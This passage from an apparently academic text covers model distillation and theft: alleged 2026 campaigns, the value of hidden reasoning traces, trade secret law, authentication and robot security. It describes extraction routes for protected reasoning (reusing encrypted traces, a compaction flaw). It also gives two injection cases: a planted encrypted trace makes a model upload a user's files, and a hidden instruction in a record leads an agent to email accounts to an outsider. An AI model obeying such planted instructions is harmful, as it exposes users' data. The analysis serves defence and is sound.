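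An account holder can also become a kind of listener by forwarding other people's requests. In September 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of passing some of their own customers' requests to its model Claude. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to forward nearly 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude's Opus models, and presented the answers to users of its chatbot Kimi. Moonshot also allegedly kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, it pursued both aims at once, selling the answers and learning from them.

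Forwarding requests to Claude would also have exposed customers' confidential information. According to Anthropic, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which went to Claude with the request. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

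### The September 2026 advisory

Distillation through a paid account is the hardest case to classify, because nobody intercepts anything and the provider has sold every answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation itself legitimate and points out that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It also accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

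That is about 670 exchanges per account. In the forwarding case, the average was 56 per account over ten days, or five to six a day. Many honest customers ask more than that, so a provider can't rely on each account's volume and has to look for links between accounts.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

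The agencies allege that the companies reach the models through the providers' own interfaces, cloud services that resell the models, and aggregators that disguise who is asking. They say the companies also use proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers to detect whether a provider has started tampering with them.

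The advisory names the models each company allegedly distilled or the skills it allegedly sought. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, traffic data or sample exchanges that an outsider could check.

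Some details in these entries are odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's later versions of V3 might explain why they are listed, but not the conflict in dates. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it doesn't require a disguised account.

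The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. Scale alone doesn't establish this, because even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The inference could still be right, since a small amount of good data late in training can greatly improve a particular skill, as Muennighoff and colleagues found. It would then depend on how the companies used the data, which token counts don't measure.

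Other evidence supports the accusation. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can see customer records that outsiders cannot, but they compete with the companies they accuse. It seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, but how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less certain.

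The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make a surrogate worse without revealing the cause to the thief. They would not affect a passive listener, who records the unaltered answers sent to other customers. The provider might also suspect the wrong account and give an honest customer worse answers without the customer's knowledge. This would be dangerous if a planner or a machine acted on those answers.

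### The replies and the word "theft"

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when the advisory appeared, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li add that the advisory provides no evidence.

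Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had already answered the claim about Kimi K3 in July, when the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made it. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. Given these dates, Moonshot could hardly have used Fable's answers to build K3 from the start. But a developer can add distilled data in a last round of training, which takes far less time, so the dates do not rule out a smaller contribution. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence that K3 was distilled, and that some stressed its technical innovations.

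The two governments disagree about the facts, but even if everyone accepted them, people would still dispute what to call model extraction. Bill Huizenga, a US congressman who sponsored a bill to punish foreign distillers, called it "theft of U.S. intellectual property" (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, prefers "adversarial distillation", which it defines as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to develop models for a foreign adversary. That definition excludes an American start-up that opened the same false accounts and asked the same questions. It suits a sanctions law but is less useful to an engineer, because both kinds of distiller take the same answers from the system.

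Under Müller and colleagues' scheme, both cases would be model theft regardless of nationality, but the scheme is too broad here because it also covers legitimate requests. A customer who gives a real name, pays the normal price and has permission to train on the answers has stolen nothing, however good the resulting surrogate is. The companies in the campaigns are accused of opening accounts under false identities, in regions where they were not allowed to buy, and of breaking the terms they had accepted. If the accusations are true, this deception is the clearest wrong, and it is wrong whether or not anyone owns the answers.

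## Why intermediate representations are worth stealing, and whether they are property

A distiller who trains on a model's answers takes something that the provider has sold. Intermediate representations are usually not for sale. A carmaker would not offer the value estimates that its network sends to its planner, and developers of language models hide most of the reasoning that their models write before answering. The argument that such data are worth stealing has four premises:

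1. They are costly to produce.
2. They carry more information than the final answer.
3. Other people can reuse them.
4. Their owners normally keep them secret.

Theft makes less sense if someone could produce the data cheaply themselves or learn as much by collecting the answers instead.

The hidden reasoning of language models is the best test of the argument, because researchers have measured how much a competitor could gain from it. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, and then gives a much shorter answer. The trace is often several thousand words long. The same network writes and reads it, so the trace does not pass from a learned component to a symbolic one as HyLEAP's values do. But when a language model runs programs or searches databases, the trace also guides those steps.

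### The cost of producing them

DeepSeek says the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in computing, and turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

A single trace costs far less than the model that produces it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, calculated that 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, each with a summary of its reasoning, would cost $173.28, or less than two cents each. HyLEAP's network computes a value in only a few milliseconds. A thief avoids the expense of the model only if enough of these traces or values together can reproduce its ability.

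In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), Tamber, Xian and Lin sent texts to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, recorded the embeddings and trained their own models to reproduce them. For under $300, their copies rivalled the originals at finding relevant passages. Embeddings are good training data because each one contains so many numbers. OpenAI's larger model returned 3,072 per passage, and at its 2024 price of $0.13 per million tokens, embedding a million passages of 100 tokens would cost $13. Neither company has published what it spent on training, so outsiders can't calculate how much copying saves, but $300 would barely cover a day's pay for one of their engineers.

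### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and answers 408. Its trace might contain 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. A second model trained on the answer alone would have to discover the method, whereas one trained on the trace can imitate the steps and then apply them to 17 × 25.

The training objective shows the same difference. For a question x, a trace t and an answer y, the second model, known as the student, learns by reducing

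−log P(t | x) − log P(y | x, t)

Here P is the probability the student assigns to the text. Without the trace, only −log P(y | x) remains. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens in the data of Zhang and colleagues, and the student gets a correction for each token.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with R1, which shows its reasoning. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions, once with the reasoning traces and once without. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, JEEBench contains problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

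| Test | Student | Before training | Answers only | Traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 71.2% | 61.0% | 72.2% |
| MATH500 | Llama | 42.1% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| JEEBench | Qwen | 28.3% | 21.6% | 43.7% |
| JEEBench | Llama | 16.6% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen | 28.9% | 25.4% | 33.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama | 13.1% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

Training on traces produced better scores than training on answers alone in all six comparisons, by as much as 22.1 percentage points. But Qwen's gaps are larger than its gains from the traces, because training on answers alone made it worse at all three tests. Compared with its scores before either kind of training, Qwen trained on traces gained 15.4 points on JEEBench and only one on MATH500. Llama became worse at programming even when trained on traces.

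*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap, to which the same caution applies. Llama-3.2-3B solved 57.7% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on traces and 5.2% after training on answers. Much of the difference is probably because a small model that learns to state the answer at once can no longer work it out in writing.

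O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI compared student models trained on exact traces with ones trained on high-level summaries, and those trained on exact traces learned coding and defensive security tasks better. Zhang and colleagues found that adding summaries can even lower performance. Qwen scored 27.6% on JEEBench after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, but 1.6% when they added its summaries.

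A trace may also contain more than a student model needs. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to write a plausible trace from a question and its answer. Its traces mostly left out R1's dead ends, and Qwen scored slightly higher on MATH500 when trained on them than when trained on the real traces (74.1% against 72.2%). The difference is about ten problems out of 500, so it could be chance. On JEEBench, Qwen scored at least 6.6 points higher with the real traces.

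### Whether anyone else can use them

Any language model can train on text, but a value estimate is meaningful only under one system's rules. With HyLEAP's published rewards and a discount factor of 0.98, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay, a goal 50 steps away is worth about 364 points and a collision five steps away about −904. If a rival's planner used the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.95, the same goal would be worth 77 points and the same collision −774. The rival would have to divide the stolen goal value by 4.7 and the stolen collision value by 1.2, so no single conversion factor works. A thief who wanted to use the values directly would need a planner with the same rewards and discount factor.

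Embeddings have a similar problem. Two services may place the same sentence at different coordinates, so a stolen database of embeddings is of little use with another company's search model. But this protection is weakening. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating embeddings from one model's coordinates to another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. A thief can avoid the problem more simply by copying the embedding model, because the copy uses the original's coordinates. This is a reason to copy a commercial model even when a free one searches equally well.

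How well the training data fits the student model may matter for text too. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples from coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In one version, Wang kept Fable's answers but replaced its traces with new ones in the style of other Qwen models. The student scored 68.3% on one coding test, up from 64.6% with Fable's original traces, and 59.5% on another, up from 52.4%. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from a familiar style.

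The evidence for this is thin, because Wang ran each version only once. On the first test, the student trained with Fable's own traces scored 66.5% partway through training, fell to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6%, so a final lead of 3.7 points means little. The second result is firmer, because the rewritten traces led at every checkpoint. If that result holds up, a stolen trace is less useful than a good imitation, but making the imitation still requires the stronger model's answers.

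Some representations also go stale, as a pedestrian's position does within seconds. But a recorded state and its value remain a correct training example, so the 7.2 million pairs an hour in the earlier invented example would still be useful for training a surrogate the next day. They gradually become less useful as the owner retrains the network or changes the rewards. A reasoning trace that correctly solves an equation stays correct, but few developers will want last year's traces once a better model is available.

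### Why developers hide reasoning

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for distillers and notes that companies typically obscure them. They do so partly for competitive reasons and partly because a trace may contain dangerous information or private data that the model leaves out of its answer.

Providers still need the model to reread its reasoning when a conversation continues. Many avoid storing that reasoning by encrypting it, so the customer can't read it, and sending it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message.

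Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (July 2026) that this encryption did not tie a trace to one customer or conversation, and often not even to one model. They could pass a stronger model's trace to a smaller model from the same provider, whose weaker safeguards made the text easier to extract. However, the other Claude models they tested could not read Claude Fable 5's traces. The researchers recovered traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models without breaking the encryption. They had no originals for comparison, but the lengths of the recovered traces roughly matched the providers' token counts. They estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720 at Claude Haiku 4.5 prices.

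The flaw also exposed other people's secrets, and for those people, the theft of an intermediate representation was also theft of their input. Developers often publish records of their sessions with coding agents, including encrypted traces that they cannot check. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the traces in 6,708 published sessions, and 328 of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. Real users had exposed 62 keys to online services and 33 passwords, among other things. Some items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, and some users had probably deleted them from the readable text before publishing it.

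### The compaction flaw

The providers added new safeguards, and by August the attack no longer worked. That month, the security firm Xint found a way around OpenAI's safeguards. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, explains that OpenAI had stopped its models from reading each other's reasoning, but this safeguard did not cover compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation and returns it as an encrypted item. The model that wrote the reasoning also did the compacting, so it could read the trace and copy it into the new item. Other OpenAI models could read that item, and two older ones repeated its contents.

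OpenAI had restricted one kind of encrypted item, but another could carry the same text. Xint recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol at every reasoning level it tried. Becker argues that raw reasoning is far better training data than final answers because it includes dead ends and self-corrections, and that the flaw allowed distillation on a large scale. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, points out that Xint did not report training a model on the recovered reasoning. The claim about distillation therefore rests on experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues.

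OpenAI confirmed the flaw, deployed a fix on 23 October 2026 and paid Xint $6,000, but did not publicly describe the fix. It had already described a real campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which reports that operators had been extracting protected reasoning since early July. They did this by manipulating their exchanges with OpenAI's models, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database.

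On 20 November, OpenAI described its defences more fully in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's interface now drops the hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message in the conversation, and that a filter checks whether the model is passing its reasoning to outside tools. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

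That is a large improvement, but 0.2% of a million attempts would still yield 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used in their best small set. OpenAI would probably notice a million attempts from one account, but they would be harder to notice if spread across thousands of accounts. A test also covers only the attacks its designers include, and the August safeguard blocked one route for reasoning but left compaction open.

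Hiding reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for these tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Earendil, a company that builds tools for language models, similarly complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that customers who change providers can't take the encrypted reasoning and compactions with them in usable form, so they keep only part of a session they paid for.

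### Substitutes for the secret

A competitor may not need the secret. Zhang and colleagues used a model to reconstruct GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning traces from its answers and summaries, then compared them with R1's open traces. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench with either set. R1 solves 87.1% of these problems and GPT-5.4 mini 85.1%, so a competitor with free access to R1 had nothing to gain from GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning on this test.

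The result changed when the thief had only a weak open model. Qwen scored 19.7% after training on the weak model's traces. It scored 31.6% when Zhang and colleagues used those traces only to learn how to reconstruct reasoning, then applied the method to GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Hidden reasoning is therefore worth most when the model that produced it is much better than any the thief can download. Even then, hiding the reasoning protects only part of its value, because the thief can reconstruct it fairly well from the answers.

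This objection is weaker for a private hybrid system, because no open model has learned a particular carmaker's rewards and a decision such as "brake" reveals very little about the values behind it.

### Theft as preparation for an attack

The BSI study lists preparing a manipulation as the second motive for theft. Müller and colleagues note that an attacker can build a surrogate of the learned component without first stealing every model and record in the system. The attacker can then test manipulated inputs on the surrogate, where the operator won't see the failures, and use only the most promising one on the real system.

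An attacker with HyLEAP's values, for example, could look for dangerous situations that the network rates too highly. The planner's lower bounds might still prevent a crash, but the attacker would know which situations to try first.

Several of the objections no longer apply when the goal is to attack the planner. The attacker needs values that fit that planner, even if they fit no other. An open model that reasons equally well is a poor substitute because it may have different weaknesses. However, the data still become outdated once the owner retrains the network.

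Panfilov and colleagues showed that an encrypted trace can carry an attack. They had one OpenAI model reason about an instruction to send presentations to an outside server, then inserted the encrypted trace into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to edit a slide, it treated the planted reasoning as its own and wrote a script that also uploaded the file. The user could not have noticed the instruction, because the encryption that protects the reasoning from theft also hides it from the user.

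### The legal tests for a trade secret

Copyright does little to protect reasoning traces in the United States. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and a trace that a model writes by itself has no human author. Owners therefore rely mainly on contracts and trade secret law.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, requires that people in the relevant field neither generally know the information nor have easy access to it, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person who lawfully controls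 it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Neither law requires the information to have been expensive or to contain more than the final answer. Those two premises may help to prove its value, but the case depends on secrecy. The tests would probably give these results:

| Information | Is it secret? | Does secrecy give it value? | Protective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the developer's own servers | Yes, unless published | Yes | Usually strong |
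| Weights inside a product on sale | Doubtful if buyers can easily read them out | Yes | Depends on encryption and licence |
| One embedding sold to a customer | Not from that customer | Hardly any | Few |
| A company's database of embedded internal documents | Yes | Yes, if the documents are valuable | Depends on access controls |
| One value estimate | Perhaps | Hardly any | Often none |
| A long recording of states and values | Yes, as a collection | Possibly a lot | Weak if the link is open |
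| Hidden reasoning traces | Yes | Yes, if no open model supplies an equivalent | Encryption and contract terms |

The EU directive excludes trivial information, which would probably rule out a single value. But it protects a collection whose "precise configuration and assembly" is secret, even if some of its parts are known. A carmaker might therefore have a claim to millions of recorded values as a collection, but not to any individual value. If it sent them over an unprotected link, a defendant could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and the carmaker could lose its legal claim as well as the data.

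Whether providers took reasonable steps to protect hidden reasoning is a harder question. Panfilov and colleagues write that the cryptographer Matthew Green told providers in May 2026 that customers could reuse encrypted traces outside their original context. By Green's account, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. A defendant could cite that warning to argue that the providers failed to protect the traces. The providers could answer that the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect ones, and that they changed their systems after the second report.

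Whether a trade secret is property depends on the country and the purpose. The US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data a company had submitted to the government. The EU directive expressly creates no exclusive right to secret information. Under both US and EU law, a competitor who independently trains a network that estimates the same values may use that network freely.

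### Interception, reverse engineering and breach of contract

The same weights can be stolen or obtained through lawful study, depending on how someone got them. US law counts theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage among the improper means of acquiring a secret, but expressly excludes reverse engineering. The EU directive likewise forbids unauthorised access and copying, but lets people study, take apart and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid duty not to.

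A stranger who taps the link between another person's planner and network is therefore in the weakest legal position, and may also break wiretapping laws. Someone who buys a camera and reads the weights from its memory, as Naskar did with a Jetson module, has a much better defence, because the owner of the weights never agreed to reveal them but sold the object that contains them. A licence that forbids such study can remove this defence in the EU. In the US, violating the licence is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that the breach alone makes the reverse engineering improper.

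A ban on training with a model's answers limits what customers may do with the answers but does not require them to keep the answers secret. A customer who breaks the ban can owe the provider damages, but the provider would find it hard to sue a third party who later uses the answers, since that party never agreed to the ban. A trade secret claim can also reach third parties. Under the EU directive, for instance, a court can stop a company from selling goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret if the company knew or should have known about the theft.

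The number of requests can also matter. *Compulife v. Newman* concerned a website that gave anyone free life insurance quotes from a database. The defendants used a program to collect about 43 million of them. A US appeals court held in 2020 that the database could remain secret although every quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment that the collection had been improper. A provider could compare this with distillation, where each answer is harmless but the collection reproduces the model. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes were entries in the secret database, while a language model's answers are not pieces of its weights.

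Using false accounts strengthens the provider's case, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. If the allegations in the September 2026 advisory are true, the companies it names would have trouble presenting their work as ordinary reverse engineering. The provider would still have to show that the companies acquired a secret, which is easier for hidden reasoning than for answers any subscriber can read.

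In *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (August 2025), a US appeals court held that an owner must eventually describe its secrets precisely, but need not do so before the two sides exchange evidence. A precise description is easy to give for a file of weights, but would be much harder for a "style of reasoning" that a rival's model had supposedly absorbed.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He was allowed to open the files at work, but that was no defence to taking them. A month later, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's complaint that OpenAI had stolen its secrets by hiring its employees, but allowed xAI to amend it. The complaint alleged that employees had taken files, but did not adequately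 allege that OpenAI had encouraged them or used what they took. A provider that accuses a rival of distillation may face the same difficulty, since logs of suspicious requests do not show which models the rival trained on the answers.

None of these cases decided whether extracting hidden reasoning through a paid account is closer to espionage or to reverse engineering. A February 2025 lawsuit by the medical search company OpenEvidence against its competitor Pathway raised a similar question. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had opened an account using a medical professional's identity, then used crafted prompts to obtain the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's model.

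A trade secret may also have to give way to the rights of the person it concerns. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A credit score is a value estimate about a person, so a company whose hybrid system passes one from a network to a rule engine could have to provide the same kind of explanation.

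## Authentication: deciding who may use the interface

An obvious step for a carmaker that wants legal protection for its network's values is to control who can request them. This takes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling the interface, such as the planner in a particular car. Authorisation decides what that caller may do, such as request the value of a traffic state but not download the network. A system that authenticates its callers but gives them all the same rights, including downloading the network, could identify who downloaded it but not prevent the download.

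Müller and colleagues recommend securing the interface of a hybrid system by "appropriate authentication and cryptographic means", without going into detail.

### A connection in which both sides prove who they are

Suppose that the planner and the network of a car built like HyLEAP run on separate computers. Each has a private key, which it never shares, and a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the component's digital signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A typical connection then works like this:

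1. At the factory, the carmaker signs a certificate for each component, which states the component's name and public key.
2. When the planner connects to the network, the two exchange certificates and check the carmaker's signature on them.
3. Certificates are not secret, so a thief may have copied one. Each side therefore sends the other a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and the other side signs it. A recording of an old signature would not match the new number.
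4. The two sides agree on a session key, a temporary secret for this connection.
5. Whenever the planner makes a request, the interface checks whether the planner may use that function.

The two sides can agree on a session key even if someone is listening. In a toy version of the usual method, both use the numbers 5 and 23. The planner secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The network secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The planner then calculates the remainder of 10⁷, the network calculates the remainder of 17³, and both get 14. A listener who saw 17 and 10 could find the secrets by trial and error here, but not with the numbers used in practice, which are hundreds of digits long. Each side also signs the number it sends, because otherwise a thief between them could agree on a separate key with each.

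Both the network and the planner have to prove their identity because a thief could impersonate either. A thief posing as the planner could request values from the network, which is output theft, and a thief posing as the network could receive the planner's pictures of simulated states.

| Step | Theft it stops | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Theft of the model, input or output by a stranger with an invented identity | Someone with a copied certificate |
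| Challenge | The same thefts by someone with a copied certificate | Someone with a stolen private key |
| Session key, used to authenticate messages | The same thefts by someone who takes over an open connection | A silent listener |
| Session key, also used to encrypt messages | Interception of inputs and outputs, and of the model if it crosses this link | Someone inside either computer |
| Permissions | Model theft by a known component that has no need to read the model | A component that copies what it may read |

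Authentication alone does not prevent passive eavesdropping. The planner and the network can verify each other and every message but still send the messages unencrypted, so that anyone on the link can read them.

### Permissions for four roles

Under least privilege, a common rule for permissions, each role gets only the functions it needs. In the hypothetical car, the learner is the program that runs the network, and the maintenance account belongs to a garage.

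| Function | Learner | Planner | Developer | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the network's weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Install new weights while the system is stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Request the value of a state | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read recorded states and values | No | No | Yes | No |
| Check which weights are installed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restart the system | No | No | No | Yes |

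Only the learner can read the weights, because it has to load them. The developer already has the original file and can install a new version without read access to the old one. The garage can check the version by comparing hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and nobody can work out the weights from it.

The table allows 7 of the 24 combinations. Under these rules, a thief with the planner's, developer's or garage's credentials cannot download the network, but could still build a surrogate from the new values available to the planner or the recorded values available to the developer. Even the right to restart the system could help a thief who has tapped the GPU link, because the weights cross that link during a restart.

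These permissions apply only to callers who go through the interface, which Naskar's attack on the Jetson module did not.

### How robots publish their data

Robot software is a good practical test because robots often combine learned perception with a planner. Many developers use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) lists warehouse robots, NASA's VIPER rover and the self-driving software Autoware among the uses of ROS 2.

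A ROS 2 program consists of nodes that exchange messages on named topics. In a self-driving car, one node might publish camera images, a second might run a neural network on them and publish a list of objects, and a planning node might subscribe to this list and publish a path. The object list is an intermediate representation, and its topic is the interface between the learned and symbolic components.

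A node publishes to a topic without choosing who receives the messages. If nobody has switched on security, a thief's program on the same network can subscribe to the object list as easily as the planner can, which is unauthorised use rather than interception.

ROS 2 has a security extension, SROS 2, which uses the security features of DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2. ROS 2's documentation describes six files for each "enclave", a group of one or more nodes that share a policy. Three establish the enclave's identity: its certificate, its private key and the certificate of the authority that vouches for it. The other three contain a certificate for the authority that grants permissions, the rules for the whole system, and the enclave's permissions. A carmaker could use these permissions to let the planner, but not a diagnostic tool, subscribe to the object list. But if a developer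 puts both in the same enclave, they get the same permissions.

Security is off by default, even if all six files are present. After a user switches it on, a component with faulty files still starts without security features unless the user also changes a second setting to "Enforce". The operator may therefore believe that a component is protected when it isn't.

Many teams never switch security on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that they often forgo it because configuring it and managing the certificates is burdensome. Speed is another concern because security adds processing to every message, and a four-legged robot may send 100 to 1,000 control messages a second. *SROS2*, written by the security tools' developers, acknowledges that users find it difficult to configure encryption and authentication separately, and that the process for renewing certificates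 and keys still needs improvement.

### What researchers found on real robots

In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues searched the entire IPv4 address space, which then covered most of the public internet. They found robots whose sensors and motors anyone could access. With the consent of a research group at a US university, they read images from its robot's camera and moved the robot. Without that consent, reading the images would have been input theft and moving the robot would have been manipulation.

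Later studies found similar weaknesses in commercial robots. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes using DDS messages to take full control, without authenticating, of a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme published a way in August 2026 to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range without pairing or a password. An intruder with full control can read a robot's files and memory, which makes all three kinds of theft possible regardless of the permissions set on its topics.

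Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that the G1 sent sound, images, spatial data and the state of its motors to external servers without the user's explicit consent. Authentication would not have prevented this, because the robot was connecting to the servers it was built to connect to. The manufacturer had encrypted the robot's configuration files, but with fixed keys, so they could be decrypted offline.

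These studies show that particular machines were vulnerable to theft, but not how common such machines are. They also describe what researchers were able to do, not actual crimes. According to a 2025 review quoted by Mayoral-Vilches, no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoid robots.

### Zero-trust guidance

Traditional networks often trust any device already inside them, so a thief's program could subscribe to an unprotected topic. Zero trust is a design approach that removes this automatic trust. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* explains that in the BSI's version, designers assume an attacker has already got in and give every user, device and program minimal rights.

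In August 2025, the BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI applied this approach to language models in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. A summary by the Colombian university Uniandes lists six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated environment
- monitoring, reporting and control
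- threat intelligence
- awareness

French and German watchdogs want LLM systems to verify identity and authorisation continuously, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). They also recommend limiting each system's access rights and having people supervise critical decisions. Their guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe particular technologies. They warn that "residual risks may remain" even if a developer follows every principle.

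The principles concern language models, but continuous verification would also suit the invented car. If the interface checked the planner's identity only at the start of a journey, a thief with the planner's stolen key could keep using an open connection after the carmaker cancelled the key. Checking every request would block the thief's requests as soon as the key was cancelled.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises developers to keep authorisation decisions outside the language model and never to let the model authenticate anyone, as Campus Technology reported in *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024). The symbolic part of a hybrid system is a suitable place for these decisions, because a symbolic rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, whereas a cleverly worded request may cause a language model to make an exception.

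Excessive permissions have become a more prominent concern. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for language models. ANSSI published a guide to securing AI agents, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, on 30 October 2026.

### Authorising each action

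A permitted user's agent can still do something the user never wanted. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to prepare a financial report and email it to the finance director. One of the records the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to email the accounts to an outsider. The employee has logged in and is allowed to send emails, so the identity check succeeds and the agent sends the accounts to the outsider.

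The July 2026 proposal *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* addresses this problem with a system called Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS). It puts a symbolic controller between the neural planner and the tools that the planner wants to use. In the example, it would work like this:

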